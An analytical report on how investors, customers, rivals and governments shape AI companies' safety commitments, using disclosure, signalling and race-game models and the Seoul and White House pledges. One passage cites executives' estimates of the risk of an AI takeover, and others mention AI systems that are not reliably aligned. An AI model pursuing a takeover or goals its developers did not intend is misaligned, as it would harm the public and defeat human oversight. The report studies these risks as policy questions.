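# How incentives in AI companies shape their public safety and alignment commitments

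## What AI companies promise in public, and who is listening

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier AI companies, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. All three publish a good deal about the dangers of their own work, in essays by their leaders, safety policies, test results and pledges to governments. Until recently no law required them to publish any of it, and they still choose most of the wording. Competitors, investors, customers, recruits and governments all have some influence on that choice.

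AI companies make four kinds of public statements about safety: hopes, plans, promises that apply once a stated condition is met, and reports required by law. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), expressed a hope at the time of an international AI summit in May 2024, calling for "robust safety measures to align AI systems with human values". The UK government included the remark, along with many from other companies, in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that no company yet has a clear method for it. A company that hopes to "solve alignment" sets no date or test, so nothing it does later can show that it broke its word.

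When a company publishes a safety plan, outsiders can compare it with what the company later does. xAI's Risk Management Framework, as it stood in late 2025, covered thresholds, metrics and procedures that xAI "may utilize" to manage the safety of its models. The word "may" leaves xAI free to do something else. The passage appears in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

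In the version of its Preparedness Framework that METR compared, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that reached its "High" capability threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". This is a conditional commitment, a promise that takes effect only if something else happens, such as a model reaching a danger threshold or rivals making the same promise. It is worth more than a hope because OpenAI could break it. Its weakness is that OpenAI also runs the tests and decides what counts as "sufficiently" minimized.

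California's SB 53 removes part of that discretion. The law has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), and it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Anthropic now has both a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework written with legal duties in mind, according to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026). Anthropic risks its reputation if it departs from the voluntary policy, whereas the state can enforce a framework that falls under the statute.

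A public commitment is a published statement that a company will do, or refrain from doing, something an outsider could in principle check. This usually includes promises to act when a stated condition is met, but not expressions of hope. Much of what companies publish is instead voluntary disclosure, which is information that no law requires and that the company chooses how to measure. Pistillo and colleagues collected what companies disclose about handing their own research over to AI. Anthropic reported that its model led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026. OpenAI reported 5.7 days of AI effort per day of human labour in November. Even if both figures are accurate, they measure different things, so a reader cannot tell which company has handed more of its research to AI.

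### The audiences

Frontier companies need investors' capital early. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), SB 53 covers models whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so ten thousand chips would need almost four months to reach that threshold, even with no idle time and no failed runs. The company pays for this before the model earns anything, and it is usually paying for the next model by the time the current one sells. Using models inside the company also costs money. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that about 30,000 AI agents are doing research and engineering there at any one time. Google and Meta can cover these costs with advertising revenue, but Anthropic and OpenAI had no older business and have relied on outside money.

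The people who provide that money want to hear about growth, but a company must also list risk factors in its securities filings, which are warnings about what could harm the company or the value of its shares. Some developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This gives directors some legal room to spend on safety at shareholders' expense, but doesn't require them to do so.

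Business customers can refuse to sign a contract. A bank that builds a service on another company's model wants the model to behave predictably, so evidence of testing helps to sell it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a list of pledges that AI companies endorsed in 2023, describes red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults) as "essential for building successful products". The same sentence also cites public confidence and national security. Testing can serve both safety and sales, but the two conflict when a test result would delay a product.

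Researchers are hard to replace and can leave for a competitor. They also speak out as a group. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, had 1,134 signatories on 28 July 2026, according to a copy made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, perhaps because they thought signing was risky. A company that wants to hire or keep such people has a reason to sound careful, whatever its leaders privately think.

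Governments are an awkward audience for AI companies because they both write the rules and buy software. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI law on 2 June 2026, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The timing shows that OpenAI speaks when lawmakers are deciding, but it proves nothing about sincerity. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, OpenAI described good rules to European readers as "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". Governments can withhold a great deal from AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, and that the Commerce Department later had one of the company's new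 models suspended within days of release.

When an AI company makes a promise, its rivals can copy it, or they can profit by carrying on while that company holds back. The second possibility matters a great deal to frontier companies because they expect AI to help build its own successors. Pistillo and colleagues quote the industry's expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". If that is right, a company that holds back for a few months could lose far more than the revenue from that period.

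The public decides what to buy, how to vote and whom to trust, mostly without reading the companies' safety policies. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post on the May 2024 pledges, claimed that people paid almost no attention to what the existing policies contained or whether companies followed them, and that a company could publish a nearly meaningless one unnoticed. That was one observer's impression, and specialists have since gone through the policies line by line. Some publish scorecards, outside assessments that grade companies against a fixed list of safety practices. Most people who hear anything about the policies probably hear it through these scorecards.

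### From the White House to Seoul

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There were eight pledges. The companies undertook to

- red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
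- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges".

The sixth commitment can be checked, since a company either publishes a report with a major new model or does not, but the eighth only expresses a hope.

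The pledges applied only to sufficiently powerful models, and sources differ on the threshold. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, quotes a definition that limited the pledges to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", while the text in the White House archive sets the threshold at the company's own most advanced model. Under the industry-wide wording, the pledges would not cover a company's best model if a competitor's was more powerful. Ee and O'Brien also noted that the companies did not explain how red-team results would affect a decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to let anyone download one. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, which left open whether the pledges would help bring about a law or reduce the pressure on Congress to pass one.

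Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework. A safety framework is a company's published policy for severe AI risks, which sets out what the company tests for and how it will respond. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published outlines of their safety policies before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit that autumn, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

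On 21 May 2024, at the follow-up summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most demanding text so far. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, check how close its models came, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

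Signatories still kept a good deal of freedom. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, so a smaller developer might decide in good faith that none of its models qualify.

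The deadline led more companies to publish safety policies. METR found three companies with detailed policies in the August 2024 edition of its comparison (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and counted twelve in the March 2025 edition. By then four more organisations had signed, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. The index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

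### What a safety framework contains

In most frameworks, the company describes how its model could contribute to a catastrophe, decides what level of ability would make that possible, tests for that ability, and ties safeguards to the result. For example, in the version of OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons that METR compared, a model reached "High" if it gave meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known threat, and "Critical" if it could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI required safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical, whether or not it meant to release the model.

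METR sorted the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine elements in December 2025.

| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updating | How and when the policy may change | 12 |
| Weight security | Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
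| Capability thresholds | Abilities that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Halting deployment | When the company will hold back a release | 9 |
| Evaluation timing | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that tries to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

Every company kept a way to change its policy. Only eight described conditions for stopping development, and five did not commit to testing their models at full strength. Without such tests, a model can cross a threshold unnoticed. These counts record only whether a policy includes an element, not how strong that element is. METR is also not neutral, because it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from SaferAI, another nonprofit, is harsher. It scored the same number of frameworks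 against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent.

Frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but they differ beyond that. Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists further differences in how often companies test, how much margin they leave below a threshold, and whether their last resort is to pause development or to delete the model.

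Zhu counted twelve developers in September 2026, the same total as in March 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai and Mistral, both Seoul signatories, had yet to publish. Companies have instead focused on revising their existing policies. Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 when METR made its comparison, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4. The table is therefore partly out of date. Some of the revisions affect the triggers themselves. Meta, for example, has replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to a high-risk model.

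### The same sentence from different companies

Sixteen companies signed the same commitment in Seoul not to build a model they could not make safe. Some had already published a framework, others wrote one by the deadline, and more than two years later several still have not published any. Since the wording was identical, nobody could have used it to predict which companies would publish. Not publishing a framework is also hard to interpret. Z.ai has published none, yet Zhang signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. According to the Future of Life Institute, nobody in the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it.

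Conditional promises are even harder to interpret. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had voiced support for a pause. Each made this conditional on well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. A company that sincerely wanted to stop but feared that a less careful rival would take its place would make this offer, but so would a company that liked how the offer sounded and expected the condition never to be met.

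The claims that a company believes its public safety commitment, gains from making it, and is bound by it each need separate evidence. All three can be true at once. A safety policy can win customers and also express sincere belief, so finding a commercial motive does not disprove the belief. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it. A costly signal is an act that reveals a company's priorities because a company with other priorities would not accept the loss. Companies gave up very little on the day they signed in Seoul, but a company that held back a finished model under a published threshold while competitors sold theirs would give up a great deal.

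## What economic theory predicts about which promises are published

Economists worked out the basic theory of voluntary disclosure between 1973 and 1983, with salesmen, job applicants and company managers in mind. AI companies are in a similar position because they know more about their product than their audience does and choose how much to disclose.

### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that sellers may reveal everything they know even when no law requires it. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman knows several facts about a product. He can withhold any of them, but he cannot lie, because buyers can check what he tells them. Buyers know that he wants the sale, so they assume that anything he leaves out is unfavourable. Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

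The same reasoning applies to safety work. Suppose the quality of AI companies' safety work ranges from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If all the companies stay silent, the audience can only assume the average, 0.5, so every company above 0.5 gains by publishing proof. The remaining silent companies then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 gain by publishing too. Economists call this process unraveling, and it repeats until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

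In Milgrom's proof, a seller can always reveal everything, so no seller will settle for a report that leads buyers to underrate its product. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so if none of their estimates is too low, none can be too high. Every seller therefore ends up with the same reputation that full disclosure would bring.

For this to work, disclosure must be free, outsiders must be able to check the facts, and the audience must notice what is missing and draw the right conclusion. The last condition is hard to meet for people who do not read safety policies. Suppose half the audience treats a silent company as average, while the other half reasons as Milgrom's buyers do. Even if disclosure is free, the worst third of companies then do better by staying silent than by publishing. An article on VoxEU, an economics site, concluded that policymakers should help customers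 understand what a company's silence implies.

Milgrom also assumed that buyers can tell when the seller is withholding information. This assumption fails if outsiders don't know which tests a company has run. A company that never tested its model for a dangerous ability has no result to hide, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one that tested and withheld the result. In theory, companies therefore have a reason to avoid tests whose results they might not like. This may be why several safety frameworks contain no commitment to full-strength testing, though the cost of such tests could also explain it.

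In a second version of the model, the buyer can absorb only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that any unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. A company that publishes hundreds of pages of test results with a one-page summary is in much the same position, since most people will read only the summary.

### What a disclosure cost changes

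Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a fixed cost of disclosure stops the unraveling partway. Let q be the quality of a company's safety work, again spread evenly from 0 to 1. The audience pays the company b for each unit of q that it believes the company has, and publishing proof costs c. Suppose companies below some threshold t stay silent. Their average quality is t/2, so each of them receives bt/2. A company exactly at the threshold would receive bt − c by publishing, and it must be indifferent between the two:

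bt − c = bt/2, so t = 2c/b.

With b = 1 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4 and 60 percent of companies publish. If the audience cares half as much, so that b = 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.8 and only 20 percent publish. A company with q = 0.7 publishes when b = 1, because it gets 0.5 by publishing and 0.2 by staying silent. When b = 0.5, it would get only 0.15 by publishing and still 0.2 by staying silent, so it stays silent even though its safety work is just as good. Once b falls to 0.4, no company publishes.

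Silence also becomes harder to interpret when the audience cares less. Silent companies average 0.2 when the audience cares a lot and 0.4 when it cares half as much. In the second case, an outsider who assumed that every silent company was reckless would be wrong about many of them.

For an AI company, c includes much more than staff time. A detailed account of how it protects its model weights could help a thief. Rivals can learn from a test result how far the company has progressed, and a plaintiff can compare a precise description of a procedure with what the company did. The reward b also depends on the audience. Business customers will pay for evidence that a model behaves predictably, but few will pay more because the company has a good plan for stopping its own research.

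Economic theory predicts that companies publish the practices that some audience rewards and that they can reveal with little harm to themselves. METR's counts fit this fairly well. Every framework described safeguards against misuse of released models, which customers want anyway, and nearly all covered the security of model weights, which a company can mention without giving details. Conditions for halting development were less common, although all of these companies had agreed in Seoul to stop in the extreme case. The counts don't show whether a company that published no stopping rule has a private one or none at all.

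Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) summarises a later result of Verrecchia's that the more precise a firm's information is, the lower its threshold for disclosing it, because withholding precise information does the firm more damage. If that holds for AI, companies will publish more as safety tests become more precise. At present, a company with a poor result can plausibly say that the test was unreliable.

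A company may also not know what its audience wants to hear, which is the subject of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018). This problem is acute for AI companies because they have several audiences at once. Suppose a company finds that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If it discloses this, a government might value the candour or restrict the model, and an investor might see either a legal risk or proof of a powerful product. When disclosure could bring either a reward or a penalty, keeping quiet is often safer.

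### Cheap talk and costly signals

Outsiders can in principle check published test results, but when a company makes a promise, nobody can yet check whether it will keep it, so the disclosure model no longer applies. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk covers this kind of statement. In the model, an informed sender can say anything without direct penalty, and a receiver acts on the statement without being able to check it. The receiver learns something only if the two want roughly the same thing.

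Suppose a company can claim "we put safety first", and the audience wants to trust it exactly as much as its safety deserves, with safety and trust both measured from 0 to 1. If every company wants 0.1 more trust than it deserves, such claims can separate companies into two groups at most. Companies below 0.3 admit to being weak and receive a trust level of 0.15, while the rest call themselves strong and receive 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two levels, so it has no preference between the groups. Finer claims aren't believable because companies would exaggerate. If companies want 0.25 more trust than they deserve, the audience learns nothing from the claim.

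An AI company that wants as much trust as it can get, however safe it actually is, is in that last position. Careful and careless companies will both say that they put safety first. The hope for "robust safety measures" that Zhipu's chief executive expressed in 2024 is cheap talk in this sense. It may have been sincere, but a less sincere executive could have expressed it just as easily.

Michael Spence's 1973 paper on education and jobs explains how a company could make its promises more credible. Employers cannot see ability directly, but a degree can reveal it if able people find studying easier than others do. The degree works as a signal even if the student learns nothing useful, as long as earning it would take a less able person too much effort to be worthwhile.

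Delaying a finished model could work in the same way. Suppose a delay costs any company 5 in lost sales. A careful company values the accidents it might avoid at 3, so its net cost is 2, while a careless company's is the full 5. If customers and recruits reward a reputation for care with 3, only the careful company delays, and observers can tell the two apart. If the reward rises to 6, both delay and observers can no longer tell which is careful. Stronger public demand for caution can therefore make companies behave more cautiously while making their behaviour a worse guide to what they believe.

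The example also assumes that outsiders know how much the company gives up by delaying. A company gives up much less if its model is not ready or it has too few chips to serve customers. This matters a great deal when interpreting the later evidence on actual pauses and delays.

### When two companies would both rather pause

Several companies have said that they would pause if their rivals did. Whether such a conditional commitment can hold depends on what a company gains by proceeding while its rivals wait. Suppose two companies each choose once whether to pause or proceed. In the table, company A's payoff comes first, and x is the payoff for proceeding alone.

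| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, x |
| **A proceeds** | x, 0 | 1, 1 |

If x is 2, each company prefers to pause if the other pauses, because 3 is more than 2, and to proceed if the other proceeds, because 1 is more than 0. Both pausing and both proceeding are therefore stable outcomes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. A company will pause if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do so. It proceeds only if it doubts the other will pause, and visible compliance removes that doubt. Both companies therefore want to keep a promise to pause if the other does, when the promise includes a way for each to check on the other.

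If x is 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by proceeding whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. Seeing that a rival has paused no longer helps, because a company then gets its highest payoff by proceeding. The agreement needs enforcement, such as a penalty of more than 1 for the company that breaks it.

Repetition can sometimes replace an outside enforcer. If the companies make this choice repeatedly, and one breach ends cooperation for good, a company that cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. With these payoffs, a company keeps its word if it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. This works only if the company expects there to be a next round. Some people in the industry expect a short lead in AI to become permanent, and a company that believes this has little reason to fear retaliation.

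AI competition is commonly described as a prisoner's dilemma. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* used this description in February 2025 to explain why companies might cut corners even when all of them would gain from moving carefully. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes it and proposes a model in which whoever builds superintelligence first either wins or causes a catastrophe for everyone, and nothing changes if both sides pause.

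Building alone is then worse than a joint pause once the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from catastrophe. Above this threshold, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The threshold is 10 percent if the loss is nine times as large as the gain, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as large. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

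One reader of the LessWrong essay objected that winning could matter more to an individual decision-maker than the model allows, since superintelligence might save that person from ageing and death. The disagreement is partly about how large the prize is and who receives it. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have each put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. If they also think the loss would be at least nine times as large as the gain, they should prefer a joint pause to building alone, and should care a great deal about how to verify one.

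AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, has proposed a more useful form of conditional promise. A company should commit to act if it gets assurance that all other frontier companies will do the same, and it should explain how it could get that assurance. Without that explanation, the company can reject any evidence that its condition has been met.

### A race won by cutting corners

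*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would choose, but doesn't include promises. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI and causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level.

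A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between the teams. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams are racing and none knows any team's ability, including its own. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it would have won anyway. These effects balance when safety equals μ/(en), where e is the hostility between teams and μ is how much ability matters to winning, relative to cutting corners. If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. Otherwise, safety falls with more teams or more hostility, and rises with μ because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

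Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when hostility is at its maximum:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that disaster is least likely when the teams know nothing about any team's ability, including their own. When they know every team's ability, a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger. But when teams know only their own ability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team taking large risks is then less likely to win.

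The harmful information in the theoretical model is about capability, so this is not an argument against publishing safety practices. In practice, the same document often reveals both safety practices and capability. When a company reports that an AI model has crossed a danger threshold, rivals also learn how capable it is.

This very simple model assumes a single race with one winner and no customers or regulators. Its probabilities follow from those assumptions and are not forecasts. The model is mainly useful for showing that teams can choose a dangerously low level of safety even when they all understand the risk and want to avoid a disaster.

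*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence. If the market is larger than a critical size, the companies race even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Commitment devices can help in some environments in the model.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that an advantage from being first leads to premature release, and that this is more likely when companies use similar technology. But competition can also slow companies down, because a company may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost to itself. From outside, this waiting could easily be mistaken for caution.

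### Warnings that speed up rivals

Most of these economic models leave out public statements about safety. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) includes them. It starts from Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but it also showed competitors that Anthropic had a model able to do this. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

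In Ding's model, a company finds solid evidence of a danger and decides whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, but a rival also sees the warning and may speed up its research, which makes an accident more likely. The rival gains most from speeding up when the company that warned is far ahead but can still be caught, and this is also when that company loses most from the rival speeding up. Advanced companies therefore stay silent more often than others with the same evidence.

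The rival does not respond to every warning, because if it did, so many advanced companies would keep quiet that most warnings would come from companies not worth chasing. In Ding's numerical example, the outcome depends on how much a company gains by reporting.

| | Smaller gain from reporting | Larger gain from reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced companies that warn, among those with evidence | 18% | 33% |
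| Other companies that warn, among those with evidence | 28% | 50% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 61% | 100% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 |

A larger reward produces more warnings but also more racing, and in the second column the racing outweighs the benefit. Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk in the model. The company would itself suffer from an accident, so it warns only if the protection is worth more than the extra danger from its rival. Outside rewards such as praise, publicity and legal protection weaken that guarantee.

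In the example with the smaller gain, when a confidential channel to defenders is added, the chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning falls from 61 to 8 percent, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold. This makes it hard to judge companies only by what they publish, since a company that reports a danger privately may do more good than one that announces it.

Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. Ding also notes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. The result depends on the rival believing that it can catch up. When a lead looks too large to close, news of progress discourages rivals instead. Ding cites two 2026 models, one by Kocourek and Kováč and one by Shao and colleagues, in which firms announce progress to discourage rivals. In another model Ding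 surveys, by Baik and Kim (2025), two competitors both choose to disclose their research spending.

### Do investors leave room for anything but profit?

All of these models take a company's goals as given. Hermle and Leicht argued in a 2024 essay that capital markets determine those goals. In their view, a company must stay at the frontier to have influence, and that takes computing power that only large technology companies and big investors can pay for. These funders will not put billions into a company that might withhold its product for altruistic reasons. If one company hesitates, they can fund another. So even a company whose founders care about safety above all has to act as a profit maximiser.

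Hermle and Leicht concluded that unusual corporate structures and safety frameworks last only until they become expensive, and that outsiders should treat AI companies' policy work as ordinary lobbying. Their main example was OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, Microsoft came close to taking over most of the company's staff and computing power within hours, and Altman returned within days.

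Hermle and Leicht make a strong case about what a company must do to survive, but they conclude too quickly that it must maximise profit. A company that needs outside money has to offer investors an acceptable return, but that return may be well below the highest possible if many investors want to buy in. OpenAI raised billions while its structure capped investors' profits, and Anthropic has raised money as a public benefit corporation. However, OpenAI later dropped the cap, as Hermle and Leicht would have expected.

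Founder control weakens the argument in some companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, which can fund its AI work from advertising revenue, so investors can't dismiss him or easily cut off the project's funding. He could spend heavily on safety at shareholders' expense, yet Meta has softened its response to high-risk models. A founder with control can sacrifice profit for safety, but also for goals that increase risk.

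Customers will pay for safety, and Hermle and Leicht accept that a safe and reliable model is often the best product, so the theory also predicts that a profit maximiser would do real safety work and publish it. But customers pay mainly for protection from failures that would affect them. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the company, and no customer has a reason to pay the full price of preventing it. Racing might still make a company more careful in one respect, because after a serious accident it could lose investors, staff and political goodwill just when it needs them most.

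Liability makes careless behaviour more expensive. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through tort law, the law of compensation for harm, and that openness reduces the liability of responsible developers. One way voluntary standards gain this force, Wildeford explains, is that courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do. A practice that starts as a voluntary promise can therefore become the standard for the whole industry, including companies that never promised it.

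Liability gives careful companies a reason to publish what they do, and it gives all companies a reason to avoid precise promises that they might break. A cautious lawyer would suggest wording such as xAI's "may utilize". Liability also deters the largest potential harms least, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

A company's reputation depends on whether anyone is watching. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford uses this example to argue that companies can withdraw such commitments with little immediate penalty. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that when one company weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow. Once they do, the first company's reputation suffers less, because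 its rivals no longer look better.

Because of these pressures, Hermle and Leicht's argument is more convincing about promises that are expensive to keep than about cheap ones. Anthropic's later removal of its promise to pause fits their prediction. The company's loss of the Pentagon contract fits less well, although a profit maximiser might also have refused the Pentagon's terms if it feared losing researchers who were worth more than the contract.

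## How companies describe themselves: superintelligence and public optimism

Company leaders can write at length about the future without making promises they could break. Their essays are still useful evidence, because leaders use them to explain what they are trying to build and why the public should want it. The best-known example is *The Gentle Singularity*, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on his personal blog in June 2025. He wrote that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". He was putting a research goal ahead of ChatGPT, which already had hundreds of millions of users and was what most of them knew OpenAI for.

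### Dated forecasts and an undated plan

Writers on AI use "singularity" for a point when machines overtake people and progress becomes too fast to predict. Altman argued that it had already begun and would feel gradual, because each new ability soon becomes routine. He wrote that systems able to work out new insights would "likely" arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do real-world tasks "may" arrive in 2027. He predicted that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s, and that the cost of intelligence would eventually fall close to the cost of electricity.

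The 2026 forecast came true. By September an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman had not expected this so soon. The correct forecast supports his judgement about how capable AI will become, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI can make such systems safe.

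On safety, he wrote that the "best path forward might be something like" two steps. The first is to solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably "learn and act towards what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure was social media feeds, which are very good at keeping people scrolling but work against what they want in the long run. The second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Users would have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds" that society would set.

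None of this commits OpenAI to anything an outsider could check. Altman named no test for deciding when alignment is solved, no level of danger at which OpenAI would stop, no budget and no deadline. He did not say that OpenAI would hold off on the second step if the first failed. It is also unclear who is responsible for the first step, because he sometimes used "we" to mean "the whole industry, not just OpenAI". OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment pledge had included both a budget and a deadline for the same problem.

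He was much more exact about electricity and water. He wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours and 0.000085 gallons of water. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a long critique of the essay, points out that the first figure was close to an outside estimate of 0.3 watt-hours. Disclosure theory would predict this contrast, because many people were asking about energy use, the numbers were flattering, and OpenAI lost little by publishing them.

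Different readers could each find something they wanted in the essay. Investors could conclude that demand for data centres will keep growing, since Altman described a "flywheel" in which the economic value created by AI funds more infrastructure. Researchers deciding where to work could see a company with a larger goal than a chatbot, whose leader believed that "most of the path in front of us is now lit". People worried about their jobs would read that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but also that the world will be rich enough to consider new policies. For legislators, Altman neither requested nor opposed a law.

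*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in the newsletter fasterplease, interpreted Altman's essay as a response to two pieces of bad news for the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently warned of 20 percent unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56 percent of experts. The timing fits this interpretation, though the newsletter's author was only guessing that Altman knew about the survey.

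### Objections to the essay, and a defence of it

Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his views and then objected to most of them. His main complaint was that "solve the alignment problem" names the problem without offering a method. He also thought the two steps conflict. AI systems that give users a lot of freedom will do what each user wants, which may not be what people "collectively" want. Altman left society to resolve this, and Mowshowitz called that passing the buck.

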